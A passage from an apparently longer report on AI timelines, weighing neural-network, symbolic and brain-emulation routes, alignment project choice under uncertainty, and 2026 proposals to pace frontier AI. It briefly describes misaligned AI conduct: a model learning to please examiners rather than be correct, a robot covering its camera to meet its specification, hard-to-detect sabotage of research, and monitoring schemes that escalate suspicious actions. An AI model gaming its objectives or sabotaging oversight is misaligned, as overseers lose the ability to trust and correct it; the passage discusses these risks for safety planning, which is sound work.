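The formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, but cheaper computing helps both networks and emulation. Suppose that computing is equally likely to keep getting cheaper or to stall. In the first case, networks have a 60% chance of success by 2050 and emulation has 35%. In the second, they have 20% and 5%. The averages are still 40% and 20%, and symbolic AI stays at 2%. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 74.5% in the first case and 25.5% in the second, so the overall chance is 50% instead of 53%. It is lower because networks and emulation tend to succeed or fail together.

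However the routes are connected, the total must be between 40%, the figure for the likeliest route, and 62%, the sum for all the routes. This limits the error from assuming independence, and a forecaster who is unsure about the connection can report the range. Computing also probably has a weaker effect than in Sandberg's model, because a lack of data about living neurons now seems to limit emulation more than hardware does.

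Some connections work the other way. If networks stalled, investors might move money and researchers to emulation, and an international ban on more advanced AI might not cover brain research. Either would make emulation more likely in the futures where networks fail, which would raise the combined probability.

### Brain research may help networks first

Bostrom predicted in The Conversation that emulation research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude emulation. This is plausible because an emulation needs nearly all the parts of a brain to work together, whereas an AI developer can use a single principle as soon as somebody discovers it.

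*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would do harm by advancing AI. It also argues that such partial success is much more likely than solving nearly all of them.

If Bostrom is right, a breakthrough in brain research brings forward the dates for both emulation and brain-inspired AI, but can make emulation less likely to come first. If brain-inspired AI counts as a neural network, the estimate for neural networks should include part of the benefit of emulation research.

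The main reply is that neuroscience now contributes little to AI. In a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong user djbinder estimates that neuroscience speeds up AI progress by about 3% on average, though the most likely figure is zero. Neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit for breakthroughs over the whole history of AI, but only about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. On these figures, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The calculation is rough and comes from an appendix that djbinder produced with help from the language model Claude.

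The reply is convincing as long as networks keep improving, but emulation has a chance of coming first only if they stall, probably for decades. AI developers would then have the strongest reason to look for ideas in the brain. They would also have far better data than researchers had over the past 15 years, perhaps including a complete mouse connectome. djbinder considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which would speed up AI progress by 10% on average, and thinks this estimate is generous. Bostrom's argument is still relevant to forecasting which route comes first.

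### How soon emulation could follow AGI

Advanced AI could also speed up emulation. It could correct the tracing of neurons, design experiments and write better simulation software, but it could not make tissue grow or absorb chemicals much faster. djbinder estimates how long the remaining physical work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | Time | Why it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
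| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Researchers must scan at least one brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour, probably more than once |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many machines work in parallel |

The steps have to happen largely in this order. A mouse emulation would be a poor test if we didn't know the rules that neurons follow. Scanning destroys the human brain, so people would want to know beforehand which molecules the scan must capture.

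djbinder puts the total at roughly six months "at the very optimistic end". This assumes that simulations can replace most experiments, that everything works the first time, and that somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment. More realistically, djbinder thinks it could easily take over a year, and the memo's summary speaks of several years. Adding up the table gives 7 to 20 months, so even the six-month figure requires some steps to overlap.

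The starting point is also doubtful, because the estimate counts from AGI but assumes that *superintelligent* AI has removed every obstacle except the physical ones. AGI that only matches human experts might still need years to design the experiments and software. The lag would then be much longer than the one in the table, unless superintelligence followed AGI within months.

The human scan depends on microscopes that don't yet exist, which would combine the speed of one existing microscope with the sharper images of a slower method. djbinder calculates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 of them, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000. At the slower method's speed, scanning a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, so a three-month scan would need 3.6 million microscopes. Extra rounds of staining to make more kinds of protein visible would multiply the work.

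Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to learn the rules that neurons follow. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Simulating the molecules instead would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. A mouse trial of a few months also can't show whether a human emulation would keep its memory and personality for years. djbinder acknowledges this problem and suggests that a cautious project might also test monkeys.

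It is also unclear who would pay for whole-brain emulation. djbinder expects one emulation to occupy about 20,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per processor-hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Once AGI can do the same work more cheaply, there would be little commercial reason to hurry emulation.

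A faster route is possible if AI finds a better way to scan. djbinder doubts this, because any method must extract petabytes of information from the whole brain at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, but admits to not having looked hard for alternatives. A project that wanted any working human mind, rather than a copy of a particular person, might also accept a less faithful scan. Still, most of the doubtful assumptions make the lag too short. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons also doubts how much AI can speed up the whole process, which is another reason to expect a longer lag. A lag of one to several years is more credible than six months, with a substantial chance of a much longer one.

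In a simulation like Sandberg's, a forecaster can include this help with one rule:

emulation date = earlier of (date without AI's help, AGI date + lag)

Suppose one run draws 2073 for emulation without help from AGI, 2032 for AGI from neural networks, and a three-year lag between AGI and emulation. Emulation then arrives in 2035, 38 years earlier than it would without help. If neural networks become superhuman in 2033, they are still first, so the earlier emulation date does not change the date of superhuman AI.

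The help matters only if AGI takes much longer to become superhuman. With the 15-year gap from Müller and Bostrom's survey, networks would reach that level in 2047, and researchers would have 12 years to improve the emulation before then. Running more copies would be expensive, because the workforce of 10,000 fast emulations described in the first section would need 200 million processors, twice the world total that djbinder expects for the end of 2027. With present connections between chips, each copy could also run at only about five times human speed, not the ten times assumed in that section.

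## Choosing alignment work under each timeline

Alignment work is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it takes years to produce useful results. A timeline estimate helps researchers choose between projects because its date indicates whether a project will finish soon enough, and its route (symbolic AI, neural networks or whole-brain emulation) indicates whether the results will apply to the superhuman AI that gets built.

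### Whether a project finishes in time

If a project pays off after L years, it can help only if superhuman AI has not arrived by then:

P(in time) = 1 − P(arrival within L years)

L should include the time other people need to adopt the result. In *broad timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) allows about five years for a book, including a year or more after publication. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at one in five, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

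The table applies the formula to a two-year project, such as developing tests for dangerous abilities, and a fifteen-year project, such as founding a research field, both starting in January 2027. The short distribution is Kokotajlo's, as Ord reproduces it, with a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The long one is Ord's own, with a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if it were misaligned. Neither threshold is superintelligence, but both suit this purpose because alignment has to work as soon as a system could do irreversible harm.

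| Project | In time, short distribution | In time, long distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (January 2029) | 72% | 90% |
| Fifteen years (January 2042) | 19% | 45% |

The 2042 figures are rough interpolations between the few points Ord gives. To be the better choice, the fifteen-year project must achieve 3.8 times as much as the two-year one under the short distribution (72 ÷ 19), and twice as much under the long one. Some projects easily exceed both ratios. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. But Ord chose a successful example, and most new organisations don't grow like that.

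Kokotajlo's distribution predates the AI Futures Project's November update, which gave AI of roughly this kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. On those figures, even the two-year project has at most a 35–65% chance of finishing in time.

### Neglect and influence

The formula treats all arrival dates as equally important. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, instead multiplies the probability of each scenario by its "leverage", the impact a strategy would have if that scenario came true. Leverage is higher when few people are working on the problem and when one more person's work can still change the outcome.

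Suppose that work has w times as much influence if AI arrives before 2042 as it has if AI arrives later. The two-year project can help in both cases, provided AI arrives after January 2029, while the fifteen-year project can help only in the later one. The table shows how many times as much the longer project must then achieve:

| Influence before 2042, compared with later (w) | Short distribution | Long distribution |
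|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| The same | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| Three times as much | 9.4 times | 4 times |

The choice of w matters about as much as the choice of distribution. The calculation also assumes that the two-year project would still be useful in the 2040s, which is doubtful for tests written for today's models. If the project were worthless by then, the middle row would fall to 2.8 and 1.

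*Timelines to what?* compares a master's degree with starting work immediately. According to the essay, the degree is the better choice when the years after graduation matter more than the years of study, but leverage changes the result dramatically. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, who argues for giving extra weight to short timelines, partly because if AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will have joined the effort.

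### The case for concentrating on short timelines

A reader who replied to Ord's essay put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines. Work for short timelines is easier to direct at the right problems because less will change before it pays off. The danger is also greater if AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to reduce. Work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, but a project designed for the 2040s does little good if AI arrives in 2029.

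The third argument is strong for research on present models, since researchers gain skills they can use later. It is weaker for public warnings. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI once 2027 passes without incident, because many media outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a precise prediction.

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar argument about government policy. If AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If it comes in 2050, governments will only have paid early for experts and monitoring that they would have wanted anyway. The objection is that precaution also does harm, which is harder to see. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and prevent research that nobody will ever know about. The argument would also justify almost any expense if taken far enough.

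### The case for spreading the work

Forethought objects that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which funds much alignment work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 from 2027 to 2035.

Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition is less likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Together, these figures imply that a dollar spent on the 2027 scenario must reduce takeover risk 2.8 to 8.9 times as much as a dollar's worth of work in the 2035 scenario, assuming that the funder's money grows as fast as the community has. For a researcher's time, the required ratio is only 1.3 to 1.5, because nobody can save this year's labour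 and use it in 2035.

This explains why Forethought recommends that different people focus on different timelines. For reducing the risk of takeover, it favours scenarios two to ten years away, with researchers focusing on the short end and funders on the long end. For improving a future without a takeover, it favours scenarios more than ten years away. The 30–50% figure depends on political judgements that are at least as uncertain as the timelines, and Forethought calls the note rough.

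Diminishing returns are another reason to spread work across scenarios. If every doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit, the best split is proportional to each scenario's probability times its influence. If influence is three times as great for arrival before 2042 as for later arrival, the short distribution implies spending 93% of effort on arrival before 2042 and 7% on later arrival, while the long distribution implies 79% and 21%. These shares apply to a whole community, so one person can still specialise completely, and usually should if their skills suit one scenario much better than the other.

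Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for superhuman AI arriving early, while the people already working on AI risk may prepare too little for it arriving late. By 2035 the leading companies, their technology and the American government may all be different, so plans for late arrival should not depend on who holds power today.

Sarma and colleagues name investments that are useful in nearly every scenario: government staff who understand the technology, the capacity to test AI systems, and international forums. They time other policies according to what each one addresses. Security planning should use the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can start once effects on employment are measurable, but governments have to build the programmes in advance. They suggest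 reviewing long-timeline plans when, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own. But they doubt that such triggers can work automatically, since AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

### If neural networks arrive first

The developers of a neural network choose what to reward in training, but they do not write its goals. Several goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. A system that learned to give correct answers and one that learned to give answers its examiners accept would behave identically until the examiners made a mistake. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which goal a system has learned by examining its connection strengths.

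Three kinds of work address this directly. Better training methods reward the intended behaviour in more situations, interpretability research studies what a network's internal activity represents, and evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. All three can use existing models, so partial results often arrive within two years.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, but the date as highly uncertain. It therefore aims for an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers could add to their current training methods at short notice. It says that approaches with theoretical guarantees could be more robust but are unlikely to be ready in time.

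The plan is to train a model with the right goals, using AI assistance to help people judge work they could not assess alone. In case that fails, the plan also limits the harm a misaligned model could do by restricting its access and monitoring its actions. A monitor that uses few resources checks every action and passes only the most suspicious cases to a more resource-intensive review.

The plan also assumes that developers will continue to rely on learning and search at large scale. Google DeepMind considers two ways this could be wrong. If present methods stop improving, much of the research will matter less, but there will also be less danger. If a new approach replaces them, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate. The assumption is broad enough that it would probably still hold for the neural networks LeCun proposes. But Forethought suggests that present models may be unusually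 safe because, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games, they learn about human values from human writing. A system that learned mainly from video might also lack this advantage, which is a reason not to base a fifteen-year plan on language models alone.

The approach covers systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves superintelligence to later research, which aligned AI systems would help to do. This plan depends on the first line of defence, because people could not trust a misaligned model to align its successor. Close guarding might prevent such a model from causing a disaster, but sabotage in original research is hard to detect.

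It also relies on progress being gradual relative to computing power and research effort, rather than calendar time. If AI speeds up its own development, safety research has to speed up by as much. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for internal use or for governments, so testing only before public release could come too late.

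### If symbolic or hybrid systems arrive first

A symbolic system's goal is written in its code, so alignment researchers can read it instead of guessing, and can change it. They can also trace each conclusion back to the rules behind it, and sometimes prove that the program will never do a particular thing.

Even with formal proofs, developers would still have to state the right goal, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a cleaning robot is that its camera must never detect dirt, a robot that covers the camera satisfies it. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to people that covers every case, and the brittleness that made hand-written common sense fail would affect hand-written values too.

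The best-known proposal for formal guarantees is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others published in 2024. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

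The AI can be a neural network. It proposes a plan or program together with a proof, and the verifier rejects anything without a valid proof. The approach suits hybrids well because it doesn't require understanding the network.

The world model is the weakest part of this approach. Engineers can write down nearly everything that matters about a computer chip or a piece of software, but a model of how a new drug affects a patient, or how a message affects a reader, would contain errors. Those errors would carry over into any proof based on the model. The verifier also can't protect against a plan that people carry out without submitting it for verification.

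Proof has also taken a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported spending about 20 person-years proving that the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. AI systems that write Lean proofs should greatly reduce this work, but they help people less in deciding what to prove.

Verified software that keeps an AI system inside its permitted environment could be useful within a few years, and would help whichever route to superhuman AI succeeds. Guarantees about a superhuman system acting freely in the world belong with the fifteen-year projects.

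### If emulation arrives first

Supporters of emulation as a safety strategy point out that a faithful copy of a kind and sensible person would share that person's values, so nobody would have to define them. Copies of trusted people could do alignment research or supervise other AI systems. Researchers could also gradually enhance a copy, in the hope that it would keep its values, or study it as a working example of human judgement.

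In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, held a workshop in Oxford on whether faster work on emulation could produce human-like software minds before unaligned AGI arrives. The workshop was a response to shorter AI timelines, but these also leave less time to develop emulation.

Brain research could speed up brain-inspired AI, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes another problem with this plan. Emulations would probably go on to build artificial superintelligence, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk of catastrophe but lowers the later AI risk from 30% to 20%. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, only slightly below the 30% without emulation.

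Peter Eckersley, a computer security researcher, and Sandberg examined the first transition in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. They also thought that much depends on computer security, because the technology could upset the balance of power between states if attackers can easily steal computing power or the emulations themselves. The riskier order, in which emulation comes after computers are fast, now looks more likely because emulation seems to be limited more by a lack of data than by hardware.

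The 2026 memo that estimated emulation's lag behind AGI rejects the strategy on three grounds, namely cost, fidelity and late arrival. Its estimate of $40,000 an hour for one emulation, given in the previous section, leads to these comparisons:

| Comparison | Emulation | Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of skilled work | $8,000 to $40,000 | $200 for a senior professional | 40 to 200 |
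| A 2,000-word document | Several hours at $40,000 | A few cents for a language model | About a million |
| Use of 20,000 processors | One emulation | 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model | 1,250 to 2,500 |

The lower figure for an hour of work assumes that the emulation runs at five times human speed. All the figures somewhat understate the hardware needed. The central case needs about 2 petabytes of memory, which takes 25,000 processors with 80 gigabytes each instead of 20,000, and costs $50,000 an hour. The central case also assumes that the emulation can do without many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested. If it needs them all, the cost is nearly $90,000 an hour.

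The million-to-one ratio is less reliable, because a language model may use far more text in its reasoning than in the finished document, and someone has to check the result. But even if the model used a hundred times as much text, the emulation would still cost about 10,000 times more.

Emulations would be too expensive to use as ordinary workers, but a small group could still serve as trusted supervisors. At $40,000 an hour, ten emulations running continuously would cost $3.5 billion a year, nearly three times the estimated cost of the largest training run of 2025. A company or government might pay that if it could trust nobody else. If a dollar buys 32% more computing every year, the price of an hour of emulated work would fall to that of an hour of a professional's time in 13 to 19 years, or later if memory gets cheaper more slowly than processing.

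A stronger objection is that ten emulations running at five times human speed would do the work of only about 50 people, whom a government could hire instead. With 1% of the processors expected by the end of 2027, the government could run 50 emulations. They could not keep up with thousands of AI systems, so their advantage would have to be that people could trust them more.

The memo's argument about fidelity gives reason to doubt that an emulation would be as trustworthy as the person it copies. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all change how people feel or learn. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might therefore pass its first tests and then drift away from the original person's character over weeks. The scan would also kill the volunteer, and the copy might not be faithful. Even a perfect copy might not remain trustworthy with so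 much power in such strange circumstances. People can examine the internal activity of language models too, and developers put far more effort into testing them, but it is still unclear whether this makes the models more trustworthy than a good person.

Late arrival is the most serious objection. Since emulation will probably follow AGI, the strategy works only if governments stop further AI development long enough for researchers to finish an emulation. The memo models such a ban with a constant chance h of collapsing each month and a build time of T months. If early research shortens the build time by Δ months, the chance that this makes the difference is about:

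Δ × h × e^(−hT)

With T = 12 months, this is largest when h is 1/12. By the memo's estimate, $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, so the chance is only 0.9%, even if such a ban exists. The result depends on the assumption that AGI would redo most of the earlier research. If the money saved three months, the chance would be about 9%.

Emulation research is a poor choice for anyone who expects neural networks to reach superhuman AI soon. It makes more sense as a long project in case neural networks stall for decades, and a funder who sees a 10–20% chance of that could reasonably support some of it.

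### Policies that change the date

Another way to finish alignment work in time is to delay superhuman AI. If everyone's progress slowed enough to move the whole short distribution two years later, the two-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 72% to over 90%. The fifteen-year project's chance would rise only from 19% to about 21%, so a delay mainly helps work that is close to completion. Another reader of Ord's essay argued that short timelines make solving alignment less likely, so more people should work on gaining time.

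In July 2026, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made this a prominent political demand in an open letter, as reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. They suggested starting with American rules and later extending them to other countries.

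Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in a September essay. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Two more specific proposals followed in November.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants companies to agree on limits that none would cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He did not say where the first limit should be. Perplexity alone would be a poor basis, because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which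 can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

Amodei published the second proposal on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes his principles for legislation, which include a risk assessment before each new training run, outside audits with the power to block a release, and independent experts working inside the companies. He also wants the law to limit how fast AI can build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

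The wait would matter most if research accelerated sharply. In an earlier example, self-improving software doubled in performance ten times, becoming 1,024 times better, in about five months. If each doubling required a new model that had to wait 60 to 90 days, the same gain would take at least 20 to 30 months. At today's pace, the rule would delay research much less because older models could continue the work during the wait. Companies could also weaken the rule by improving the software around an approved model instead of training a new one.

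Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If the time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continue, so the actual delay may be shorter. A pause this short by one company gives alignment researchers little extra time, although it may make other companies more likely to pause too.

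### Objections to pacing

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, and that longer delays before public release would roughly preserve it. The argument holds only while Chinese companies are behind, so it supports a slowdown of months better than one of several years.

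China's agreement would remove this limit, but TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Within the United States, Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a law more likely to pass, but Trump could still veto it. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about China and open-source AI all year.

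Critics also distrust the people who would make the rules and those who would benefit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep out new competitors. The concern is reasonable, especially since Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the essay. Exempting small developers would reduce their burden, but it would not stop large companies from influencing the regulator.

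Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and that even its best safety practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, a waiting period would not help unless researchers already knew what to look for in the new model. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split over regulatory red lines, but almost all favoured less ambitious measures to make companies' work more transparent.

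Pacing also complicates forecasting, because a forecast can help to bring about the policy that makes it wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast can also help to make itself true. Chip makers used Moore's law as a schedule, which helped to keep progress on course. Forecasters can allow for the effect of policy by giving separate probabilities with and without a pacing law. If superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 without a law and 20% with one, and the law has a 30% chance of passing, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Someone deciding whether to campaign for the law needs the two separate figures, while someone choosing a research project needs the overall one.
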